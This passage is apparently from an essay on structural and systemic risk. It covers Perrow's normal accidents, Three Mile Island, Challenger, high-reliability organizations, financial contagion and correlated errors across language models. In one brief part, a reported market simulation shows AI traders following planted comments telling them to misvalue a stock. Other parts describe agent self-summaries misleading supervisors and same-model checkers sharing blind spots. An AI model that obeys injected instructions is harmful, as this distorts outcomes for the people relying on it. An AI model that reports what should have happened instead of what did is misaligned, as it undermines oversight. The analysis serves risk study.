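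The bridges were unusually low, but measuring them can't establish why. At Winner's own figure of twelve feet (3.66 meters), a bus would have been too tall for the average clearance on all four roads. Campanella agreed that the ban on buses had nothing to do with race, as NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* explains. He also found that Moses had planned bus stops at another beach, Jacob Riis Park. But Moses vetoed a railway extension to Jones Beach, and his bigotry is well documented. Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* (2021) still described the story as open to debate.

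Joerges also had a more general objection, which he repeated in a reply to critics, *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999). He doubted that designers can fix social effects in any object, whatever Moses intended. A bridge keeps someone out mainly because of rules about who may use the road, and people can change those rules. The French sociologist Bruno Latour also thought that effects come to differ from what designers planned. In Domus' *Bruno Latour* (2022), he gives the example of Parisian architects who built back stairs to keep servants apart from their employers and never expected that students would one day use them.

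These are good reasons not to infer a designer's intent from a design, but the object itself still matters. A park commissioner can repeal a ban on buses with a signature, whereas rebuilding two hundred overpasses takes years and a lot of money. Even if Moses built the bridges low for their looks, their height made the ban much harder to undo.

Even if Caro was right, the bridges are a poor example of structural harm, because a bigot who builds bridges to exclude people is misusing his position. Winner admitted that such cases were "almost conspiratorial". He then discussed buses, sidewalks and buildings that shut out disabled people, mostly because nobody had considered their needs.

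### Agency and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe took the word "structure" from social scientists, who have long argued about how much people's circumstances explain what they do. If circumstances explained everything, people would have no control over their actions, but choices alone don't easily explain why people in similar positions so often behave alike.

The British sociologist Anthony Giddens tried to get around this in *The Constitution of Society* (1984). He defined structure as the rules and resources that people draw on when they act, and argued that their actions also reproduce it. Language is the usual example. Someone who asks for directions in English has to follow rules she didn't choose if she wants to be understood. The rules limit how she can ask, but they also make asking possible. By following them she helps to keep English going, although she doesn't intend to.

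Alexander Wendt, an American political scientist, brought this idea into the study of international relations in 1987. He stressed that structure includes positions as well as rules, and that some positions exist only in relation to others, as master does to slave. In 1992 he argued that the absence of a world government doesn't by itself force states to treat each other as threats. They learn to do so from how other states treat them, and when they arm themselves, other states learn to see them as threats too. He later observed that the United States worries less about 500 British nuclear weapons than about five North Korean ones.

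This view is more hopeful than Ellul's, because people who keep a structure going can also change it, though it doesn't follow that any one of them can do so alone. A speaker who invents her own grammar will only confuse people, and a state that decides on its own to trust everyone may lose a war. Actors can therefore jointly produce a risk that none of them can remove alone.

### How competition selects technologies

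Giddens and Wendt don't explain why societies so often end up with similar technologies. Dafoe proposed an answer in his 2015 article "On Technological Determinism". Technological determinism is roughly the idea that technology follows its own path and society adapts to it. Dafoe noted that scholars mostly used the term to dismiss other people's work, and he thought a moderate version deserved more respect.

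Dafoe supplied the cause missing from Ellul's account, a selection process he called "military-economic adaptationism". Groups differ in their technologies and in how they organize themselves, and some combinations make a group richer or stronger in war. Groups with these combinations grow, conquer their neighbors or attract imitators, while the others shrink or change their ways. Eventually most of the surviving groups use the competitive technology, even if none of them wanted everyone to use it.

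Even a small advantage can eventually make a new method dominant. Suppose that 1% of an economy uses the method, and that this part's output grows by 5% a year relative to the rest. Its share of output is only 1.6% after ten years, but reaches half after about 94. Reaching half would take about 25 years with an advantage of 20% a year, and about 460 years with an advantage of 1%.

This helps explain why historians and determinists can disagree without either being wrong. Someone who studies a single decade will see inventors, customers and officials arguing over designs, and hardly any trend, while someone who studies a century may see mostly the trend. Dafoe similarly argued that each side's findings can hold at a different scale.

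Japan is one of his cases. Portuguese traders brought firearms there in 1543, during a long period of civil war, and within a few decades Japanese armies used them in large numbers. The Tokugawa shoguns ended the wars in the early 1600s and kept most foreigners out. Japanese guns then changed little for more than two centuries, while European ones improved.

Noel Perrin's 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun* presents this as a deliberate return to the sword. But Joerges pointed out that the historian Conrad Totman had rejected that account, arguing that nobody intended such a return and that it didn't happen. If Totman was right, Japan isn't an example of a country choosing to give up a weapon. The selection argument still holds, because it requires only that the pressure to improve guns fell once the fighting stopped.

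The pressure returned in 1853, when American warships arrived. Leaders of the Chōshū domain wanted to expel the foreigners and fired on their ships, and in 1864 a Western fleet destroyed Chōshū's coastal guns. Chōshū then bought Western rifles, defeated the shogun's forces in 1866 and helped to overthrow the shogunate two years later. The new government, run largely by former samurai, introduced conscription in 1873 and banned most samurai from wearing swords in 1876. These men wanted a country that could resist foreigners, and few had set out to abolish their own class, but an army of conscripts with rifles didn't need hereditary warriors.

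In a 2022 handbook chapter, Dafoe linked this kind of competition to the 2019 article by extending structural risk from safety to other things that people may give up to stay competitive, such as privacy, equality and sustainability. He also suggested that workers and liberal institutions did well over the past two centuries partly because they were useful to economies and armies. If AI makes them less useful, competition might work against them.

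### How much choice is left

Critics of technological determinism have a political objection as well as a historical one. If people believe a technology is unavoidable, they may stop arguing about whether they want it, and those who profit from it have an incentive to encourage that belief. Dotson (2015) described determinism's antidemocratic slant as well recognized.

Historical evidence also suggests that owners have had more freedom than the selection argument implies. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on new molding machines for his Chicago reaper factory. Winner writes that they made worse castings at a higher cost, and that McCormick abandoned them after three years. By then they had served their purpose of replacing the skilled workers who had organized a union. Winner also cited the historian David Noble's research on two kinds of automated machine tools, which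 had similar basic parts but very different effects on managers' control over workers. Competition may have pushed factories to automate without determining which design they chose.

Dafoe's account is consistent with these cases, because selection is only as strong as the competition that drives it. A rich company can afford to use bad machines for three years, and an isolated country at peace can keep old guns for two centuries. A small tomato grower whose rivals save $5 a ton has much less freedom to use inferior technology, and so does a government that expects an invasion.

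This reply can explain any outcome. If a technology spreads, one can say competition was intense, and if it doesn't, that competition was weak. To test the idea, researchers have to measure competition separately, before they look at which technologies spread. For Japan, they can count wars. It is much harder to find out how much a company would lose by turning down a profitable machine, especially when the claim that it has no choice comes from its own managers.

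## The view that large accidents are failures of organizations

Researchers who study industrial disasters have argued for decades that the worst accidents usually result from how an organization arranges its machines, people and information, and rarely from one faulty part or one careless engineer. If they are right, many accidents are already structural, and the usual line between accidents and structural risk is in the wrong place.

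### Perrow's normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of this kind after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that adding warnings and safeguards can't make some technologies safe, because the additions complicate the technologies and can create new kinds of accident.

Perrow summarized the theory in a later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*. Nothing that people design, build and run is perfect, so engineers add alarms and backups, which usually work. Occasionally, two or more small failures interact in a way that nobody foresaw, get past the safeguards and confuse the operators. Perrow called this a system accident. It is "normal" because the possibility is built into the system, even if it almost never happens.

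Two properties make a system vulnerable. The first is interactive complexity: parts can affect each other in hidden or unexpected ways. For example, if a chemical plant uses waste heat from one process to warm another, a broken heat exchanger disturbs both, and the operators see two sets of symptoms at once. In a linear system, such as an assembly line, a breakdown affects the next steps in an obvious order.

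The other property is tight coupling, which means that there is little slack. Each step quickly affects the next, the order is fixed, and people can't pause the process or substitute something else. Together the two properties give four cases:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam: people can understand a failure but may be unable to stop it. | Nuclear plant: a failure is hard to understand and spreads before anyone can work it out. |
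| **Loose coupling** | Post office: problems are easy to see, and there is time to fix them. | University: surprises are common, but somebody can cover for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. |

Designers can't foresee every interaction because there are too many possible combinations of parts. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs and 3.9 million possible groups of four. According to Ohio University's *Book Review*, a detailed summary of Perrow's 1984 book, he thought that 90% of interactions might be linear in accident-prone systems, compared with 99% in safer ones. With 100 parts, that would mean 495 pairs with nonlinear interactions instead of about 50.

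Perrow thought only a minority of accidents were system accidents. American nuclear plants were filing about 3,000 reports of unusual events a year. He estimated that 10% of these were serious enough to call accidents, and that 5% to 10% of those accidents were system accidents, or 15 to 30 a year. The rest were component failures, in which one thing broke and the consequences were predictable. Engineers can prevent those by trying harder. He recommended thoroughly redesigning, greatly shrinking or abandoning systems that are complex, tightly coupled and capable of killing hundreds of people at once.

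### Three Mile Island step by step

The reactor had two circuits of water. The primary circuit carried heat away from the radioactive core, and the secondary circuit took up that heat and turned to steam to drive a turbine. The accident began at about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, with four failures:

1. The main pumps in the secondary circuit stopped, probably because about a cup of water leaked through a seal and triggered a false signal. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, but the core went on producing heat, as it does for days after a shutdown.
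2. Emergency pumps started up but moved no water to where it was needed, because somebody had closed their valves during maintenance two days earlier. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have revealed this.
3. A relief valve opened to let pressure out of the primary circuit, as it should have, and then stuck open.
4. A light on the control panel indicated that the relief valve had closed. In fact it showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close it.

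All of this took thirteen seconds. The relief valve then stayed open for more than two hours while cooling water escaped through it. No instrument measured the water around the core, so the operators judged it from the level in a connected tank, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. That tank was nearly full. They had been trained not to let it fill completely, because a pressure shock could then burst the pipes, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Over half of the core melted, and all of it might have if, about two hours into the accident, someone who had just arrived at the plant hadn't worked out what was wrong. Very little radioactivity escaped, and the average dose to people nearby was about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray.

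Perrow pointed out that three of the four failures had happened before, and that the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. The fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators' actions made matters worse, but they were following their training and the instruments misled them.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission still lists "personnel error" among the causes of the Three Mile Island accident, along with poor design and broken equipment. Its *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days after the accident, listed six human, design and mechanical failures, so the number of causes also depends on who counts them.

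Perrow's claim that nobody could have foreseen the accident can also be challenged. According to NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio in 1977, along with several similar failures and mistakes. An NRC inspector raised concerns and was told to keep to his own area of responsibility. That would also be an organizational failure, but a more hopeful kind, because people can pass on a warning even though they can't plan for an interaction that nobody has imagined.

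### Organizations that rarely fail

Perrow thought that risky systems put contradictory demands on management. Tight coupling requires central control, because only people at the top can see the whole system and there is no time to debate. Complexity requires local control, because only the people closest to a strange failure can make sense of it. He doubted that any organization could combine the two.

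Researchers in California thought they had found some that did. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, reported on US Navy aircraft carriers, one of three cases they were studying, along with air traffic control and an electricity grid. A carrier has a strict hierarchy on paper, but even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck must halt flights, without asking permission, after seeing something dangerous. Sailors aren't punished for false alarms.

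Landings involve extensive cross-checking. A cable catches each aircraft as it touches down, and crews in separate compartments set four engines to suit the aircraft's weight and speed. As many as a dozen people may be listening as the crews repeat the settings, and they react at once to anything unexpected. By April 1987, aircraft had landed on the carrier *Enterprise* 250,000 times, which took about a million settings. The ship had no record of an aircraft being lost because of a wrong setting. Experienced crew members guessed that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years.

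Constant training is part of the explanation. Nearly the entire crew changes every forty months, so almost everyone on board is always teaching someone or learning a new job. Rochlin and colleagues thought this turnover helped, because newcomers question routines that a settled crew would stop noticing.

The evidence from air traffic control is harder to interpret because both theories predict that it will be fairly safe. Controllers keep aircraft at least five miles apart, which leaves a generous margin for mistakes. High-reliability researchers credit the organization for this, but Perrow used similar rules as an example of loosening coupling. *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World*, a more recent study of air traffic control, found a gap between the theory and practice.

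The researchers also chose organizations that were already doing well. Flight operations are only one part of a carrier's work, and *Organizing for Reliability*, a later volume on this research, acknowledges that the units they studied didn't necessarily represent the larger organizations they belonged to. Reliability is expensive, too. When the Navy saved money by cutting two weeks from one carrier's preparation period, the crew faced visibly higher risks. A private company with impatient customers might cut preparation time much further.

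### Near misses with nuclear weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the organizations that controlled American nuclear weapons. He used formerly classified archives to describe a series of close calls at these organizations, which had seemed a promising case for high-reliability theory because they were disciplined and well funded and had never set off a nuclear explosion by accident.

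One of his cases was a backup that could itself have caused a false alarm. In January 1968 a B-52 bomber carrying four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland, and contaminated the area with plutonium. The bomber had been circling an American radar station that watched for Soviet missiles. If the station went silent, the crew could tell commanders whether the cause was an attack or a broken communications line. But a nuclear explosion at the base could have silenced the station and the bomber together, which would have looked very much like a Soviet attack. The next day, the United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air, according to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*.

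Sagan concluded that normal accident theory explained the record better. He added that organizations often learn little from training and reviews of accidents, because people can't take in everything that happens in a large organization and groups within it protect their own interests. Perrow welcomed both reasons as additions to his theory.

A defender of high-reliability theory can reply that none of these episodes led to a nuclear explosion or a war, so the safeguards must have worked to some extent. In several bomber accidents, some of the safety systems did prevent a detonation. But a few decades without a catastrophe is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of an accidental nuclear war had been 2% a year, the world would still have had about a 40% chance of avoiding one between 1949, when the Soviet Union first tested a bomb, and 1993.

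### How Challenger's faults became normal

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. A rubber ring that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. A common explanation was that managers broke safety rules to stay on schedule.

In a 1996 book about the launch decision, the sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed. Engineers had found damage to the rings after several earlier flights. Each time, they studied the damage, judged the risk acceptable under NASA's procedures and let the shuttle fly again. Every safe return made the next report of damage look more ordinary. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". Nobody had to break a rule, because the rules allowed people to keep adjusting how much damage they accepted.

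*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching below the temperatures for which the rockets were designed. Pressure at both NASA and its contractor kept those warnings from stopping the launch, as a single warning would have done on an aircraft carrier.

Perrow didn't consider *Challenger* a system accident. He grouped it with the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India and the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl as cases where people made large, avoidable mistakes. But Rochlin and colleagues thought that Bhopal and Chernobyl met Perrow's criteria, and Kroll and colleagues cite Chernobyl as a disaster in which no single component failed. The category of system accidents is evidently hard to apply, even for people who know the theory well.

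Perrow's explanation of why avoidable accidents keep happening may therefore be more useful. He blamed pressure to produce, investigators with a reason to blame operators, and costs that fall on the public. To illustrate the last, he described a large reinsurance company that found it could earn more by moving premiums between currencies than by choosing its customers carefully. It cut the number of property inspectors and encouraged the rest to accept riskier buildings, since every new customer brought in more money to trade. More buildings burned, but the trading profits more than covered the claims. This is very close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe later meant by structure.

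### Safety as control

The engineer Nancy Leveson offered an alternative to the views of both the pessimists and the optimists. She treats safety as a problem of controlling a whole system, which includes managers and regulators as well as machines. Each level of the system directs the one below and gets information back from it. An accident happens when this control fails to keep the system within safe limits, which can occur even if every part works as specified.

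The Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999, is one of her examples. The jolt of its legs unfolding probably triggered the sensors meant to detect the ground. The software treated this signal as a landing and switched off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The sensors had detected a real jolt, and the software followed its specification.

In Leveson's method, called STAMP, engineers draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back to the controller. They then search the diagram for paths to a hazard, a condition that could lead to an accident. At Three Mile Island, such a diagram could have exposed the misleading light, because it would have shown that the operators could see only the command sent to the valve, not whether the valve had closed.

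Perrow worried that every added safeguard was one more thing to go wrong. Leveson's answer, as Kroll and colleagues report it, is that a new control helps if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the system and keep checking it against that model. A control added afterwards may well do harm. A redesign that removes the hazard is better still, since it reduces both the danger and the complexity.

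### Applying the theories to AI

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued that many AI systems belong in the most dangerous corner of Perrow's grid. Nobody can fully trace how a neural network reaches its output, so it can be unclear whether a mistake came from a sensor, the training data or an attacker. Even ordinary software contains many faults, and Maas cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code. AI systems that trade shares or defend networks also react too fast for a person to step in.

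Opacity may also keep operators from recognizing a near miss. An aircraft carrier's crew knows when two aircraft have nearly collided, but it may be unclear what a near miss would look like in an AI system.

Maas allowed for exceptions. A court that gets a biased score from an algorithm still has time to question it, and everyone involved in healthcare or transport has some interest in sharing lessons about safety. He was most worried about military use, where neither protection applies. He suggested slowing systems down outside the settings they were built for, making them easier to understand, and varying their designs so that they don't all fail together. He warned against relying on a human supervisor who may only be there to take the blame.

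His paper sorted the problems of AI into "(ab)use" and "accident" a year before the Lawfare article. Both categories contained a good deal of what Zwetsloot and Dafoe would call structure. The first included unemployment and threats to nuclear deterrence, which come from many actors using AI as intended, and the second included accidents that competition makes more likely.

Other writers started from Leveson's work. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws seven lessons for AI from Leveson's field, which has dealt with software in dangerous settings for decades. Kroll and colleagues argue that AI developers still haven't learned such lessons. They list six failings that recur in disasters: misjudging risk, bad incentives, constant rushing, hiding bad news, assuming that safe parts make a safe whole, and blaming operators, as happened with the safety driver in the Uber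 crash.

Silicon Valley Bank is their example of hiding bad news. An internal test showed that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank badly, so its staff changed the test's assumptions. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and collapsed in a run by its depositors.

Kroll and colleagues see a similar mistake when AI companies treat a good score on a safety benchmark as proof that a product is safe. A benchmark measures the model, while harm also depends on who uses it and for what. An American healthcare algorithm chose patients for extra care by predicting how much their treatment would cost. Its developers had worried about bias, but the algorithm still consistently underestimated how ill Black patients were, because they spend far less on care for the same conditions.

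Kroll and colleagues take their most practical example from the technology industry itself, where engineers who keep large websites running often agree with managers in advance on how much downtime is tolerable. If a service exceeds that limit, the company stops launching new features until it is stable again. Managers can overrule this, but they face some consequences if they do. The arrangement works partly because downtime loses the company money. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests, Kroll and colleagues think the pressure has to come from outside, for example from regulators.

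A weakness of this literature is that researchers mostly study disasters. Many organizations rush their work and discourage complaints but never have a disaster. Perrow made the same objection to accident investigators, who blame whatever conditions they find at the scene without checking how many other plants had the same conditions and no accident.

### Where AI agents sit on Perrow's grid

Maas wrote before companies began to let language models operate their computers. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, uses other software and may hand part of the work to other agents.

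Most such deployments are complex in Perrow's sense. An agent reads emails, web pages and files that other people or agents have written, and any of these can change what it does next. If it saves notes, a mistake in them can mislead it again the following week. A company may use a second agent to check the first, but if both run on the same model, they are likely to share blind spots. Supervisors often rely on the agent's own summary of its work, which, like the light at Three Mile Island, can mislead them by describing what should have happened rather than what did.

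Coupling varies much more, and companies have considerable control over it. An agent might propose a change to a program, wait for a person to approve it and keep every earlier version. That arrangement is loosely coupled, much like Perrow's university, because people have time to notice a mistake and can undo it. The same model is tightly coupled, more like his nuclear plant, if it can send payments, delete records or alter a live website without waiting for approval.

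A company can also lose its slack without deciding to. Suppose its reviewers can check 40 changes a day and its agents produce 30. If faster agents produce 60, the backlog grows by 20 a day and reaches 100 in a working week. The company can slow the agents down, hire more reviewers or check each change less carefully. Checking less carefully has no immediate drawback, and every week without a disaster makes it look more reasonable, as happened with the damaged rings on the shuttle.

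### Accidents that fail the single-agent test

Three Mile Island seems at first to pass the single-agent test. According to Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, the accident would have been a minor inconvenience if the relief valve had closed, if the operators had noticed the problem and shut a backup valve, or if they had left the emergency pumps running.

But we know this only because we know which accident happened. The test is about risk, which people have to judge beforehand. Suppose a plant has 1,000 possible combinations of small failures that could each cause a meltdown, and each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of occurring in a given year. The total risk is about 1% a year. A better valve that rules out ten of the combinations removes only a hundredth of that risk, and a more careful operator might do no better. A redesign that gives operators more time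 to think could remove half the risk.

The result changes if the whole organization counts as the agent. The plant's owner could have ordered a redesign, and NASA could have kept the shuttle on the ground until it fixed the joint. Many organizational accidents therefore pass the test only when it is applied to the organization as a whole, rather than to each person or part. Someone who prefers the older categories could still call them accidents and hold the organization responsible.

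Some accidents result from failures both within a company and across its industry. Perrow described how American petrochemical companies gave their most dangerous maintenance work to outside contractors, whose employees were often inexperienced and badly paid. The industry's safety statistics left out these workers' deaths. A company that went back to using its own trained staff would make its plant safer, but it would have higher costs than its rivals, whose plants would remain as dangerous as before.

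## The view that risk belongs to the whole system, as in finance

A careful bank can still be hurt by other banks' mistakes, because it may have lent to a careless one or bought the same bad investments. A petrochemical company with well-trained staff, by contrast, has little to fear from an explosion at a rival's plant. Economists and regulators call the danger in banking systemic risk, and have spent decades studying how trouble spreads through a financial system. The term is now also used in AI policy, often with a different meaning.

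After the 2008 crisis, the leaders of the G20 countries asked for guidance on which institutions and markets could endanger the rest. Staff at the Financial Stability Board, the International Monetary Fund and the Bank for International Settlements responded with *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), which Japan's Financial Services Agency summarized in *金融機関、市場、商品のシステム上の重要性の評価に関するガイダンス（概要）* (2009). The guidance defines systemic risk as the risk of a disruption to financial services that is caused by a breakdown in all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy. A bank's collapse isn't systemic if its customers can quickly get the same services elsewhere.

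The staff gave three main criteria for judging how much an institution matters: its size, how easily others could replace it, and how many links it has to them. They also thought no simple numerical threshold could settle the question.

### How trouble spreads between banks

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) lists the three mechanisms of systemic risk that economists usually distinguish: contagion, common exposure, and imbalances, such as heavy debt, that build up slowly and unwind abruptly.

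In contagion, losses pass from one institution to the next through debts. Suppose A owes B 100, B owes C 100, and B has 20 of its own. If A can pay only 60, B has 80 to give to C. B is ruined, and C loses 20 even though it never dealt with A. If B had 40 of its own, it could pay C in full, and the losses would stop at B.

More connections can make a system either safer or more dangerous. Suppose ten other banks each have 10 of their own money and owe one another nothing. A may have borrowed only from one of them, or equally from all ten.

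| Amount A fails to repay | A borrowed from one bank | A borrowed equally from ten banks |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | One bank fails | Each bank loses 6 and none fails |
| 150 | One bank fails | Each bank loses 15 and all ten fail |

Ten lenders can together absorb a loss of up to 100, the total of their buffers. If the loss is larger, all ten fail at once, whereas a single lender would have failed alone. With a loss of 150, the single lender's depositors would lose 140, compared with 50 across the ten banks. The denser network is therefore worse only if the failures themselves do damage, for example because ten banks stop making loans and payments. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi published a more general version of this result in 2015, for banks that also owe money to each other.

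Common exposure can cause banks to fail together even if they owe each other nothing. If they all own the same kind of mortgage bond and its price collapses, they can fail in the same week.

Falling prices can also cause further falls when investors have borrowed heavily. Suppose a fund owns shares worth 100, borrowed 90 to buy them, and must keep its own money at 10% or more of the shares' value. If prices fall by 2%, the shares are worth 98 and the fund's own money shrinks from 10 to 8. That is enough to hold only 80 of shares, so the fund must sell 18. If many funds are in this position, their sales push prices down further and force another round of selling. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the body that monitors the EU's financial system, describes the same cycle across a whole economy. Falling prices reduce the value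 of collateral and the capital of banks, so banks lend less and borrowers have to sell more.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour. Ross and colleagues put the temporary loss at nearly $1 trillion. Two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, spent months on a joint report, which described roughly this sequence:

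1. Markets were already nervous about economic news from Europe, and sellers had trouble finding buyers, according to the CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*.
2. An investment firm started to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth over $4 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. As WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains, its algorithm sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.
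3. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, added to the selling, and the futures fell by about 3% in three minutes. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which carried the fall into the stock market.
4. With few other buyers, the high-frequency traders sold contracts back and forth to each other. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

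The 9% rule increased sales as trading rose, as if all this activity meant that the market could absorb more. If trading rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, such a rule raises sales from 900 to 4,500, even if there are no new buyers. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading stopped the fall in futures, but many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes.

The official report contains some evidence against Chilton's conclusion that "there was no one culprit". The same firm had once before sold contracts on a similar scale, using a method that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 had taken more than five hours to sell. A slower algorithm might well have prevented this particular crash, though another clumsy order could have started one on a day when traders were so nervous. Some people in the industry doubted the regulators' account altogether,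 according to Euromoney's *Securities trading*.

In April 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded the same futures from his parents' house in west London. Sarao used a program that placed large sell orders and cancelled them before anyone could accept, a form of manipulation called spoofing. The orders made it look as if many people wanted to sell, which pushed prices down and let him profit. On the day of the crash, he ran the program for more than two hours and stopped shortly before the steepest fall. He pleaded guilty in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time already served and a year of home confinement.

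Sarao's guilty plea is good evidence that there was misuse in the market that day, but not that the misuse caused the crash. He had spoofed on many other days without a similar crash. His false orders probably made a fragile market somewhat worse, which is consistent with the official account.

The Flash Crash shows how algorithms that follow their instructions can do damage in combination, but it was hardly systemic in the regulators' sense. Cecchetti and colleagues note that flash crashes have so far affected only a few institutions and that prices have recovered quickly.

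### Many institutions, few models

Common exposure is the mechanism that most obviously carries over to AI. Thousands of companies already use models from a handful of providers, and Cecchetti and colleagues worry that a flaw in one model could make many institutions fail together. They think finance already has this problem, because risk managers learn from the same textbooks and four companies supply over half of the market for financial risk software. AI could make such herding worse. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) examines a version in which ordinary investors take advice from agents built on a few models. The agents' combined orders move prices, and every agent then uses the new prices in its next assessment of risk.

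How serious this risk is depends on how often different models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did accurate models from different companies.

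Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Careful human recruiters would presumably have rejected some of those people too, because they were unsuited to the job, so shared mistakes don't explain the whole 20%.

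Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked how much a second opinion from another model is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

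9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6 votes. The panel scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8% alone. But Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and a third of the items were those people disagreed on most, so some of the answers counted as errors may be reasonable readings.

Results also vary by subject. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), about 5% of the problems in a mathematics set were missed by all 17 models in one group. On a graduate-level science test, each of the 130 questions was answered correctly by at least one model, although that group had 52 models and so more chances of a correct answer.

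Correlation is only half of the problem, because models that rarely make mistakes will also rarely make them together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the relationship for two models that check the same false claims. If they wrongly accept a share *p*₁ and *p*₂ of these claims, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then the share that both accept is:

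*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The table applies this formula to two equally accurate models, with invented error rates.

| Each model's error rate | Correlation | False claims that both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 10% | 0.50 | 5.5% |

Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlations of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, using one method of reading a model's judgment from its internal activity. Choosing the second model from another family lowered the share of false claims that both accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method the share rose slightly. Halving the error rate lowers this share far more. The last row also shows that better models can have more strongly correlated errors and still fail together less often.

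That is reassuring as long as the models have good information. Ross and colleagues simulated a market for a single stock, in which AI traders dealt alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The more AI traders there were, the more closely the price followed the stock's true value. In another version, every AI trader received comments in each round claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders in this version were AI, the price was five to seven times further from the true value than when all of them traded at random.

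This result is less surprising because the false comments also told the AI traders to use the lower figure. The experiment may have measured how readily they follow instructions as much as their tendency to think alike. In a separate test of seven models, Ross and colleagues found that more capable models traded more alike, even after allowing for their shared response to the gap between price and value. Whether two models came from the same provider made no significant difference. Seven models are too few to settle the question, but the finding fits Kim and colleagues' much larger study. If it holds, a bank can't do much to protect itself from errors that models share just by switching suppliers.

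### What "systemic" means in AI policy

Dafoe called his idea "systemic" risk in 2018, before he and Zwetsloot settled on "structural", and the two are still easy to confuse. Systemic risk in finance comes from connections, such as who owes money to whom or whose software everyone uses, while structural risk comes from incentives. Competition can make two AI companies careless even if they share no lender or supplier. In the contagion example, B passes A's loss on to C because B has run out of money, whatever its incentives are.

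That example even passes the single-agent test, since B could protect C by keeping 40 of its own money instead of 20. But B has little reason to do this, because the extra 20 might earn more elsewhere and much of the benefit would go to C, which doesn't pay for it. B's incentives can therefore explain its thin buffer, while C suffers because it is connected to B. Similarly, Ross and colleagues point out that each institution has a reason to choose the most capable AI model available, even if everyone would be safer with more variety.

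The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk differently, as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the model. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

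The part of the definition about spreading resembles common exposure, because a flaw in one model can reach everything built on it. But Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh object in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) that the definition starts from the abilities of a single model, while research on finance concentrates on interactions. The Financial Stability Board calls a bank systemically important if its failure would cause wide disruption because of its "size, complexity and systemic interconnectedness" (Reserve Bank of Australia, *Identifying Global Systemically Important Financial Institutions*, 2014), regardless of how skilled its traders are.

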